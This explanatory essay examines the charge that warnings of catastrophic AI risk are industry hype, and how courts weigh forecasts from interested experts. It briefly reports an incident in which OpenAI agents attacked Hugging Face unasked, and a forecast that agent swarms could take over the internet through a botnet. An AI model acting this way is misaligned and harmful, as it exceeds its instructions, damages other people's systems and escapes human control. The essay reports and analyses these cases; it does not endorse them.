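# Claims that warnings of catastrophic AI risk are industry hype, and how courts treat interested experts

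## What the charge says and why it matters in court

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence warn that it could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death, very large economic loss or a loss of human control over the systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. Many of the best-known warnings come from the heads of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and from their current and former researchers. The hype charge is critics' claim that these people exaggerate the danger because they gain from it. Critics say that talk of catastrophe makes a product sound powerful to investors, or persuades lawmakers to pass rules that only large companies can bear. The charge also matters in court, because a law meant to prevent an AI catastrophe rests largely on what experts predict, and many of the best-informed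 experts have a stake in the industry.

### The exchange of autumn 2026

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face without being asked to. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm that was no better behaved could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours,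 and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the direction Amodei proposed.

David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House "AI czar," now co-chairs the president's science and technology council. On September 13, Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wanted the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return. Constantin also reported that he preferred product liability, under which injured people sue the maker, to a system of government approval. President Trump went further a day later, posting that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX" and that a "SICK conspiracy" was at work against AI and data centers (ABC News, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026).

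The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on September 29, promising to police themselves. On November 30, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators embedded in the companies, speed limits on AI systems that build their successors, and a general pacing of frontier development. He again rejected a full stop. VandeHei and Allen report that the plan included a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a new model to develop the next one, and government authority to block training or release. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that the regulated firms have shaped for their own benefit. He wrote that the new duties were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that other businesses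 use.

### Earlier rounds

By then the argument was more than three years old. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in developing systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Developers did not stop. Amodei dismisses the idea in the September 2026 essay on the ground that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the danger. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a 22-word statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 people signed it, including Altman, Microsoft's chief technology officer Kevin Scott, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of the methods behind modern AI.

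The hype charge came the same day. PopSci's *Big Tech's latest AI doomsday warning might be more of the same* quotes Dylan Baker, an engineer at the Distributed AI Research Institute, who called the statement "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" and said it drew attention from present harms such as exploited labor and stolen data. The media theorist Douglas Rushkoff called it a form of bluffing, but he also told the magazine, of the signers, "They mean well. Most of them."

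Sacks took up the charge in October 2025, after Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025). Clark compared humanity to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are living creatures, and said he was "deeply afraid". On October 14, Sacks answered that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said that the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later Amodei published a statement that made the same point and objected to "inaccurate claims"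 about the company's positions, as quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025).

These critics agree that the warnings are self-interested, but on little else. Baker's institute wanted regulators to do more about the harms AI already causes, while Sacks wanted fewer rules. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, by the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), rejects the charge in all its forms and lists three motives that critics allege, which are to advertise the product, to distract from present harms, and to capture the regulator.

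### Three claims inside one charge

Someone who calls a warning hype may mean that it is false, that the speaker does not believe it, or that the speaker stands to gain from it. People often slide from one of these claims to another, which is much of why the charge persuades. Amodei's forecast about the botnet shows that the claims are separate. He could be honestly mistaken about it even if Anthropic would lose money when governments acted on it. He could also privately doubt the forecast and still turn out to be right, just as a roofer who invents a leak to get work may happen to pick a roof that does leak. Or Anthropic could profit from a forecast that is both sincere and correct.

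All three claims appeared separately in the autumn of 2026. Trump's posts came closest to simply claiming that the warnings were false. The word "hoax" does suggest deceit, but Trump also asked when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Both he and Sacks dismissed the warnings, but his question is hard to reconcile with Sacks's view that the big companies can absorb the cost of strong rules. If the rules would ruin the companies, asking for them is a poor way to make money.

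Sacks also made a claim that concerns only sincerity. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the company was "gambling with our lives". Hallas (2026), in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*, reports Sacks's suggestion that the resignation was "orchestrated". Alexander points out that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in equity by leaving, which makes a staged exit less likely but does not rule it out. Even if somebody did stage it, the public would have learned something about Anthropic's tactics, but the danger Coxon described would be the same size.

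*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes the claim about gain without the other two. Dave Karpf, who has long written about the manifestos of technology executives, was willing to grant for argument's sake that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objected that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive proposed how the race should be run. A reader can accept all of this and still think the danger is real, because it implies only that somebody else should set the pace.

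An interest is something a speaker stands to gain or lose by being believed, such as money, market position, research funding or standing among colleagues. A bias is a leaning in what the speaker says or concludes. An interest is a reason to suspect bias but doesn't prove it, and a biased speaker may not be lying, since people can be biased without noticing. People's opinions on AI risk also don't always match their interests. Alexander gives the example of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Hinton, who left Google in 2023, and Yoshua Bengio warn of catastrophe without working for a major AI company, while Yann LeCun runs an AI company valued at $3 billion and is not worried.

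"Regulatory capture" is similarly ambiguous. Sacks used the phrase in October 2025 to describe a motive, a strategy of frightening people. The objection to Amodei's November plan, at least in the part that VandeHei and Allen quote, is about cost, and it would still apply if a professor who owned no shares had drafted the same rules. A legislature can answer the objection about cost by exempting small firms or scaling the duties to size. Exemptions don't answer the objection about motive, because that objection is to the evidence the legislature relied on.

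### The legal terms

That evidence can reach an American court in two ways. One is through an expert witness. An ordinary witness tells the court what he or she saw or heard, while an expert witness has training or experience that a layperson lacks and may give opinions, including opinions about future events. Each side usually picks and pays its own experts, so courts are used to experts with something at stake.

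Admissibility is whether the judge lets evidence in at all. In federal court, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence sets the test for expert testimony. The party offering the expert must persuade the judge that, more likely than not, the testimony will help decide the case, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods soundly applied. Weight is how much the jury, or the judge in a case without a jury, believes the evidence once it is in. Suppose a safety researcher who owns stock in a frontier developer testifies that a certain model could help someone build a biological weapon. A lawyer who argues that the researcher ran no proper tests is attacking admissibility, while one who brings up the stock is usually attacking weight. The difference matters because a jury never hears excluded testimony but can still consider testimony of low weight.

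The other way is through the legislative record, meaning the hearings, reports and findings that a legislature considered when it passed a law. Rule 702's reliability standard does not apply to legislative hearings, so legislators may rely on testimony from anyone, including executives whose companies the law will regulate. Amodei, for instance, testified on AI regulation to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July 2023, and he links to that testimony in the September essay.

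How closely a court later reads that record depends on the kind of law. Most business regulation survives a constitutional challenge if judges can think of a reasonable ground for it, even if the legislature collected no proof, and motives hardly matter. Courts examine laws that burden speech more closely, and some AI safety rules may be laws of that kind. A duty to publish risk assessments, for example, makes a company speak when it might prefer silence. One test for such laws, intermediate scrutiny, requires that the law serve an important governmental interest, meaning a public purpose, and not burden much more speech than that purpose needs. Judges apply a stricter test to some burdens on speech and a looser one to many plain factual disclosures in commerce, so the parties will fight over which test governs a given AI law.

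### Why forecasts make motives matter

A government defending a law under intermediate scrutiny has to show that the problem exists. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the harms must be "real, not merely conjectural". He also wrote that courts must give substantial deference to Congress's predictions, so a legislature may act on a forecast if it has reasonable grounds for it. Critics who call warnings of catastrophic AI risk industry hype are disputing those grounds.

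Showing that a witness has a stake in the outcome does little to weaken a claim about past harm. If a drug has killed people, the death certificates and hospital files are just as good evidence after an opponent proves that the chief witness for a new drug law owned shares in a competitor. Amodei's September essay describes one past event, the agents' attack on Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated it, so others can argue from the findings without relying on Amodei's word. But Amodei concedes that the attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. The catastrophe he warns of is that a more capable swarm could seize the internet within a year, and no accident report exists for that. Anyone who accepts this forecast is relying in part on his judgment of how fast models will improve, and some of the evidence behind that judgment is held inside the companies. Doubt about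 the forecaster therefore weakens the forecast much more than doubt about a witness weakens a claim of documented harm.

The charge of hype weakens some forecasts of catastrophic AI risk more than others. Some forecasts rest on tests that outsiders can repeat, and some come from people with no stake in the industry. A judge who learns that an expert has an interest has good reason to look for repeatable tests or agreement from disinterested people before discounting the expert's prediction.

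The burden of proof also changes what the charge can achieve. In a public debate, showing that a speaker stands to gain does not show that the danger is any smaller. In a case under intermediate scrutiny, the government must justify the law, and the challenger need not prove that AI is safe. It may be enough to convince the judge that the legislature had little evidence besides the predictions of people who stood to gain from the law.

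## The case that the warnings are a sales pitch or a bid for favorable rules

A company that tells the public its product may kill people would normally expect to lose customers, so anyone who calls AI warnings self-interested has to explain how the warnings help the company. Critics rely on the three motives that Scott Alexander lists: advertising, distraction from present harms, and regulatory capture. In September 2026, Lennard (2026) used these arguments against AI executives from the left in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, and three days later Coulter (2026) used them from the right in *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!*

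### Danger as proof of power

Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that the warnings help sell AI to investors and the public. AI is enormously expensive and its business model remains speculative, he observes, so investors are buying a future in which people use AI throughout their work and private lives. People will go along with that only if they think the technology is extraordinarily good, and a warning that it could kill everyone implies that it is. If AI can wipe out civilization, Serazio writes, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". He does not accuse anyone of lying. He calls the warnings "part of that sell, intentional or not", and grants that the risks can also be real.

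Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, calls such warnings "doom trolling". In *Dear AI Companies*, he asks readers to imagine Ford publishing a report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it could do nothing about this while less cautious carmakers existed. Such a report would not sell more trucks, so the sales argument has to explain why similar warnings would sell AI. The difference is that a truck fire is a defect, while the dangers AI executives describe come mostly from what the models do well. A model that can break into a bank's computers can also find the weak spot so that the bank can fix it, and a buyer who hears about the first ability learns about the second. A warning that a chatbot invents facts does not attract buyers in this way.

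Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the term "criti-hype" in his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong* for criticism that accepts a company's inflated claims about its product but calls the product terrible instead of wonderful. Vice applied the idea to talk of AI doom, and wrote that ruin is "what people tell you when they're selling something". The term applies to journalists and academics at least as well as to executives, since a critic who repeats a startup's claims gives it free publicity.

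The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a broader case in their book *The AI Con* (2025). They see little difference between "doomers", who fear superhuman AI, and "boosters", who look forward to it, because both groups tell the public that the technology is immensely powerful and more or less inevitable. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made a similar point in 2023 about Elon Musk and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The magazine said that talk of an AI apocalypse kept both men in the news as prophets of the future, though they might believe it.

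In an essay for Undark after the extinction statement of May 2023, Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, described another way that fear can sell AI, which is by making people afraid to go without it. "Doomsaying is great marketing," Calo wrote. He argued that someone who believes AI could end humanity also tends to believe that a business without it will fall behind. Governments may likewise fear that China will get ahead if they invest too little or regulate too much.

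The timing of some warnings strengthens the argument. In June 2026, days after Anthropic filed confidentially to go public, the company suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if its peers abroad agreed and someone could enforce the deal. Bloomberg Law's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put the company's value at $965 billion and reported that critics had long accused it of "doom marketing". In September, Merchant's *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (2026) said the extinction story left Anthropic and OpenAI "poised for maximal profit".

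Some of the critics' own observations fit the sales argument badly. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials he describes offer help with book clubs and children's fan letters, so the companies seem to advertise convenience to ordinary customers. If fear works as a sales pitch, its audience is probably investors, governments and prospective employees. Even investors may not like it, since Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm of September 2026.

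Newport doubts that the companies' warnings follow a plan. In an interview, PBS's *Doom Trolling* (2026), he listed several possible motives: frightening talk makes a company seem important enough that investors worry less about revenue, it attracts engineers in San Francisco who already think this way, and it may bring rules that hold back competitors. But he thought Silicon Valley's culture explained more than any of these, because people there have talked for years about machines replacing humanity and consider such talk normal. He also noticed that the companies softened their warnings about lost office jobs at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI began discussing share offerings with bankers, and then turned to warnings about AI that improves itself. Newport found the switch erratic and took the harm it did to AI's public image as a sign that nobody was following a clever strategy, though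 a cynic could say the companies chose the warnings investors preferred.

### Drawing attention from present harms

Lennard argues that, whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI. She finds the timing suspicious, because the warnings came just as people across the political spectrum were turning against data centers and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, calls the warnings a misdirection play. He complains that the chief executives talk like "passive witnesses to an inevitable danger" that somebody else should prevent, when they are building the technology themselves. Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, argues that the neglected story is that American regulators no longer function.

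Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and earlier helped lead Google's work on AI ethics, has made this argument since at least 2023. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reports that she regards the extinction story as a diversion by people who invest heavily in AI companies, and that she questions the credibility of those who praise AI's potential and then warn of its dangers. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took a similar view, concluding that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

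Calo argued that companies prefer to discuss extinction because it costs them less. Correcting biased systems, protecting displaced workers or cutting energy use requires spending money and staff time, which shareholders dislike. Calo expected action on extinction to amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to friendly laboratories. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but it describes the debate of 2026 poorly. In June 2026, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), Amodei called for federal power to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. A blocked release could cost a company much more than a workshop.

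In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argue that making extinction a global priority would take attention and money from surveillance, disinformation and job losses, because legislatures pass a limited number of laws each year, researchers can study only so many problems, and funders must choose. They don't blame anyone's motives. They add that a rule written for a hypothetical future may handicap work on present problems. A limit on publishing AI models openly, for instance, could make it harder to prevent monopolies. Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google, so at least one senior figure in the industry wanted the public to worry less about extinction, which counts against the claim that the industry as a whole promotes the fear.

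Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter, broke the argument that extinction warnings distract from present harms into premises and checked them. One premise is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they found no evidence that the warnings caused this, and ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear of extinction. Another premise is that technology executives dominate the policy debate. They answer that academics, politicians and civil society groups also signed the 2023 statement. Even if both premises were true, present harms would not necessarily get less attention, since new money can pay for work on both present and future problems.

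*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to human survival. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not in tone. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various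 outcomes, how likely the outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The extinction headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and by 0.25 in June. The same readers also rated AI's capability to cause immediate harms slightly higher, by 0.18 points in February and 0.12 in June, whereas they should have rated it lower if the headlines had distracted them from those harms. The June increase for immediate harms could be due to chance once Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested.

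One result suggested that the warnings distract people from immediate harms. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after correction (p = 0.051, against a threshold of 0.05). In the larger June experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Participants in June also thought AI more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophe, and thought those harms more likely. In the University of Zurich's summary, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes concluded that discussion of long-term risk was "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems".

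These experiments are good evidence against the simplest form of the argument, in which a frightened reader forgets about bias and lost jobs. They are much weaker evidence against Richards and colleagues' version. Survey participants can rate every danger highly, but a legislative committee with time for only one AI bill has to choose which danger to address. The participants also answered after reading five headlines, not after three years of them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people attribute human qualities to AI, also concludes that the evidence counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Nobody in this debate has produced a comparable measurement for legislatures.

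The argument also depends on a clear line between speculative and present dangers, which events have blurred. In 2023, Calo wrote that he saw no obvious path from chatbots to systems that could escape control. By September 2026, Barrett's neighbors in New Jersey had read about the July attack by OpenAI's agents and were asking their member of Congress about self-improving machines taking over the world. Anthropic had also reported that criminals and state-backed groups were using its models to design bombs and pathogens. Bode dismisses extinction as unsubstantiated but accepts that bad actors may use AI to develop biological weapons or dismantle an energy grid, and that automated hacking has reached a frightening new stage. Bode thus accepts as real much of what frontier developers now warn about.

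### Rules that only large firms can afford

The economic argument behind the charge of regulatory capture comes from George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Stigler argued that industries usually acquire the regulation they live under, and that it mainly serves them. The state can give an industry benefits it cannot get in the market, above all the power to keep out new competitors. A few firms share the gain, so each has good reason to spend money on lobbying, while the cost is spread over millions of customers who each lose a little and rarely notice. Politicians need votes and campaign money, and the organized firms can supply both.

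Stigler's best-known example was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the American airline business. *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026), a column published by The Alpena News in September, repeats the example, noting that the board never approved a new trunk carrier (a major long-distance airline) in 40 years. The column defines capture as a company taking control of the officials who enforce a law it cannot repeal. That definition fits AI poorly because Congress has not yet created an agency for the companies to take over. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, therefore makes the same complaint without calling it capture. He argues that big business doesn't need to capture these regulations because it originated them.

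Stigler's theory does not explain why the public would accept such rules. Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked as a regulator in Washington, gave an explanation in a 1983 article, *Bootleggers and Baptists*. In the American South, Baptists campaigned for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought it wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers could quietly reward the politicians for doing so. The two groups never had to meet. The Baptists were sincere, so proof that the people who warn about AI are sincere does not refute a charge of this kind.

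The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the story of the Baptists and bootleggers to AI in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. In his version, the Baptists are people who truly believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a small cartel of AI suppliers and shielded it from startups and open-source software, which anyone may download and modify. He also counted many of the Baptists as bootleggers, writing that anyone paid a salary or grants to spread panic about AI is "probably a Bootlegger".

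Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research team Google Brain, told the *Australian Financial Review* in October 2023 that some large technology companies would rather not compete with open source and were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction". A company that runs its model on its own computers can watch users and cut off the dangerous ones, but an open-source developer who has published a model cannot. A legal duty to prevent misuse may therefore require the company to hire some staff but amount to a ban for the developer.

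Eric Miller, a technology adviser in Washington, applied the argument to Anthropic in the Washington Examiner column. He argued that only rich companies could pay for the independent tests Amodei wanted, and that a ten-person startup could not staff a complex compliance program. Smaller firms would leave the market, and their customers would have to buy access from a company such as Anthropic. He compared this to brand-name drug makers designing an approval process so expensive that no generic drug could pass it.

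A simple calculation illustrates Miller's point, which Sacks later made in his remark about fixed costs. Suppose a safety law costs every AI company $5 million a year for testing, audits and paperwork, and each company's profit before the law is 20% of its revenue.

| | Large firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Compliance cost | $5 million | $5 million |
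| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Profit after the law | $1.995 billion | loss of $1 million |

The large firm may even come out ahead, which would give it a reason to ask for the law despite the cost. At a 20% margin, it earns back the $5 million if the law protects $25 million of sales (only 0.25% of its revenue) that smaller competitors would otherwise have taken.

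The result depends on the law applying equally to both firms. California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risk, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and a firm with revenue of $20 million could hardly build one. The calculation therefore matters for mid-sized challengers, for which $5 million might be 1% or 2% of revenue, and for small firms that adapt a larger developer's open model. It also leaves out duties that are not fixed costs. If a mandatory wait before using a new model cost the large firm 1% of its yearly revenue, that firm would lose $100 million, 20 times the compliance cost, while a small firm that builds no frontier models would lose nothing.

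Sacks has gone beyond the argument about costs. In August, the investor Gavin Baker said on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world (Fortune, 2026). Sacks called this "hubristic" and repeated that Amodei was using fear to obtain favorable rules. Baker's account is hearsay, and Amodei disputed it in a post on X.

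Matt Stoller, who writes about monopolies, reaches a similar suspicion from the opposite political direction in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* (2026). He says that executives "engineered a slow-motion panic" while Anthropic was preparing a share sale that would make many of its worried employees rich. He also doubts that the companies have a sustainable business, since they are probably unprofitable and face cheaper open models from China. A company in that position would have a strong reason to want protection from competitors. Stoller acknowledges that the technology is improving and that some dangerous events have happened, but he objects that the companies are asking to write the rules themselves.

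### Researchers outside the companies

An obvious answer to these claims is that many people who warn of catastrophe own no shares in an AI company. Critics reply that these people are less independent than they seem. Much of the money for research on catastrophic AI risk has come from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, which mainly distributes the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has supported training programs for young researchers and the Center for AI Safety, which organized the 2023 extinction statement. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in *Politico* that the foundation was funding the salaries of more than a dozen fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

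Some of the funders also had ties to the companies. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who led that round, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute and funds safety research. FTX invested $500 million in Anthropic in 2022, and $6.5 million of its money went to the Center for AI Safety the same year. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy for years, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and took a job at the company in 2025. Stoller describes the safety movement as part of the network that once surrounded Bankman-Fried. Members of that network practiced effective altruism, a philosophy of doing the most good with limited resources.

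Funding and career choices can make warnings about AI less independent than they appear, even if the funders and researchers are all honest. A foundation that considers AI dangerous gives grants to people who agree, and its fellowships attract students who already worry. Researchers who come to doubt the danger will probably move to other work, while colleagues who still believe in it stay, review one another's papers and sign one another's letters. After some years, a statement with hundreds of signatures may reflect far fewer than hundreds of independent judgments.

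The order of events counts against a purely financial explanation of the warnings. New Lines Magazine traces the ideas behind them to LessWrong, a web forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Its members worried about AI when there was little money in it, long before anyone could buy shares in Anthropic. The magazine still recommends skepticism toward a community that has thought about one subject for so long, but adds that this history does not make the community wrong.

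Critics found a more direct financial stake in July 2024, during the fight over SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety plans and, later, to hire outside auditors every year. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors. That month Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, launched Gray Swan, a startup he had co-founded that sold tools for assessing the risks of AI systems. Opponents pointed out that a law requiring audits could create customers for his company.

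Hendrycks gave up his equity in Gray Swan. "I divested in order to send a clear signal," he told the news site TechCrunch in August 2024, and he challenged the bill's opponents among venture capitalists to "follow suit". He also argued that the bill served the industry's long-term interest, because a major accident would do more than any law to stop AI's progress. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September. Hendrycks supported it both before and after divesting, so his stake was probably not the reason for his support. The evidence is limited, since he divested under public pressure and changing sides would have embarrassed him. Divesting also didn't affect the center's funding or his standing as its director, which were the interests at issue in Andreessen's wider version of the charge.

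### What the charge predicts

A critic can explain almost any behavior as self-interest after the fact, saying that a company opposes a safety law to protect its profits or supports it to shut out competitors. The charge can be tested only if it rules out some behavior, and an observation is useful evidence only if an honest company would probably have acted differently. Support for a transparency law that costs companies little, for example, is weak evidence, because a company that feared a catastrophe and a company that wanted good publicity would both support it.

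If the warnings are advertising, we would expect companies to talk more about danger when they are raising money and less when the talk starts to hurt sales. We would also expect them to emphasize their models' frightening abilities, say little about errors or failures of their own safeguards, and sound calmer in private messages than in public statements. Newport accuses Anthropic of exaggerating the hacking skills of its Mythos model. Outside tests of such a model can show whether a company described it accurately.

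If the distraction argument is right, the companies and politicians who talk most about extinction will resist, or at least neglect, laws on privacy, bias and labor. Such laws, and funding to address present harms, will also decline or grow more slowly as talk of extinction increases. A company that supported laws on both extinction risk and present harms would be hard to reconcile with the argument.

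The regulatory capture theory makes the most testable predictions, because lobbying leaves records. A company seeking protection from competitors should favor fixed costs, licenses and limits on open models, with thresholds low enough to cover its smaller competitors. It should oppose duties that fall mainly on itself, such as legal liability for damage, government power to stop a training run, or a delay before it may use its best model. The text of a proposal is better evidence of the company's motives than the speech introducing it, and the amendments the company requests in private are better still.

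If the charge is true of researchers outside the companies, experts whose income depends on the safety funders should be much more worried than equally knowledgeable experts whose income does not. Researchers who leave the network or sell their shares should also become less worried over the following years.

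## The reply that the warnings are sincere and costly

Alexander calls every version of the hype charge "clearly false" and thinks it is easy to refute. He argues that experts with no company to promote are just as worried as company staff, and that the heads of the AI companies were worried before they ran them. Some of the experts he lists gave up or risked money to speak.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the charge of fear-mongering differently. They are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warned about AI long before OpenAI existed, and their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that a race to superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, they write that we can learn a little from chief executives' motives about how far to trust them, but hardly anything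 about the danger.

By that reasoning, a researcher who gives up a fortune to warn the public has proved nothing about whether AI is dangerous. Evidence of sincerity can only rebut the charge that the speakers don't mean what they say. That charge still deserves an answer, because legislators who can't judge the technical arguments have to decide whom to believe.

### Experts outside the companies

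The best-known independent experts Alexander cites are Hinton and Bengio, and he says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. That is true of Bengio, a professor in Montreal, but Hinton had worked at Google for ten years before he left in May 2023. Hinton wrote on Twitter that he had left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, which he said had acted very responsibly. He was 75, so he probably gave up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have. Alexander reports that Hinton has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 50%.

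Alexander also quotes Bengio as saying that he "regretted his life's work". The phrase seems to come from Hinton, who told the *New York Times* that a part of him regretted his. Bengio told the BBC only that he felt "lost" over his life's work. The slip doesn't affect the argument, since Bengio has warned of catastrophe many times, including to the UN Security Council in July 2023.

The views of two famous scientists don't show what the field thinks, particularly when LeCun, who shared their prize, disagrees. Alexander therefore cites a 2024 survey in which Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power. That figure includes futures in which people survive but no longer control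 their own affairs.

Grace has run the survey four times. The *FAQ* she wrote for AI Impacts, the research group behind it, explains the method through the 2023 round. In that round, her team wrote to about 20,000 researchers and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The team paid people to answer, and the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that worried researchers would have no special reason to accept. The survey had four differently worded questions about extinction or something like it. The median answer was 5% on three of them and 10% on the fourth, which suggests that the share of researchers above 10% depends partly on the question.

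The survey shows that worry about catastrophe is common among researchers who have no frontier developer to promote. It is harder to say whether they are "just as concerned" as the companies' own staff. In 2023 the median answer was at least 5% among researchers in both industry and academia, but "industry" includes every firm that publishes AI research, and Alexander gives no separate figure for frontier developers. Grace herself calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She argues that they are mainly useful for disproving the old assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried.

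### People who were worried already

Even without the safety funders' money, lists of worried experts would suffer from self-selection, because people who already fear AI are more likely to go into safety work. For example, say 50 of 1,000 AI students fear a catastrophe, and 40 of those 50 go into safety research, along with 10 of the other 950. Then 80% of the safety researchers fear a catastrophe, compared with 5% of the students, even though nobody has learned anything new.

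The group of safety researchers was also once very small. Alexander counts Paul Christiano among the independent voices, because Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found a safety nonprofit and later spoke of a 50/50 chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. But in 2017, as Alexander's own quotation from that year shows, Christiano and Amodei were OpenAI's entire safety team. Because they were close colleagues, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two strangers would be.

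This objection is much weaker against the survey. Grace asked participants in 2023 how much thought they had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only 10.3% called it a particular interest of theirs, so safety researchers probably made up no more than about a tenth of the sample. Among those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median chance of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for everyone. These respondents are unlikely to have filled in a long questionnaire out of passion for the subject.

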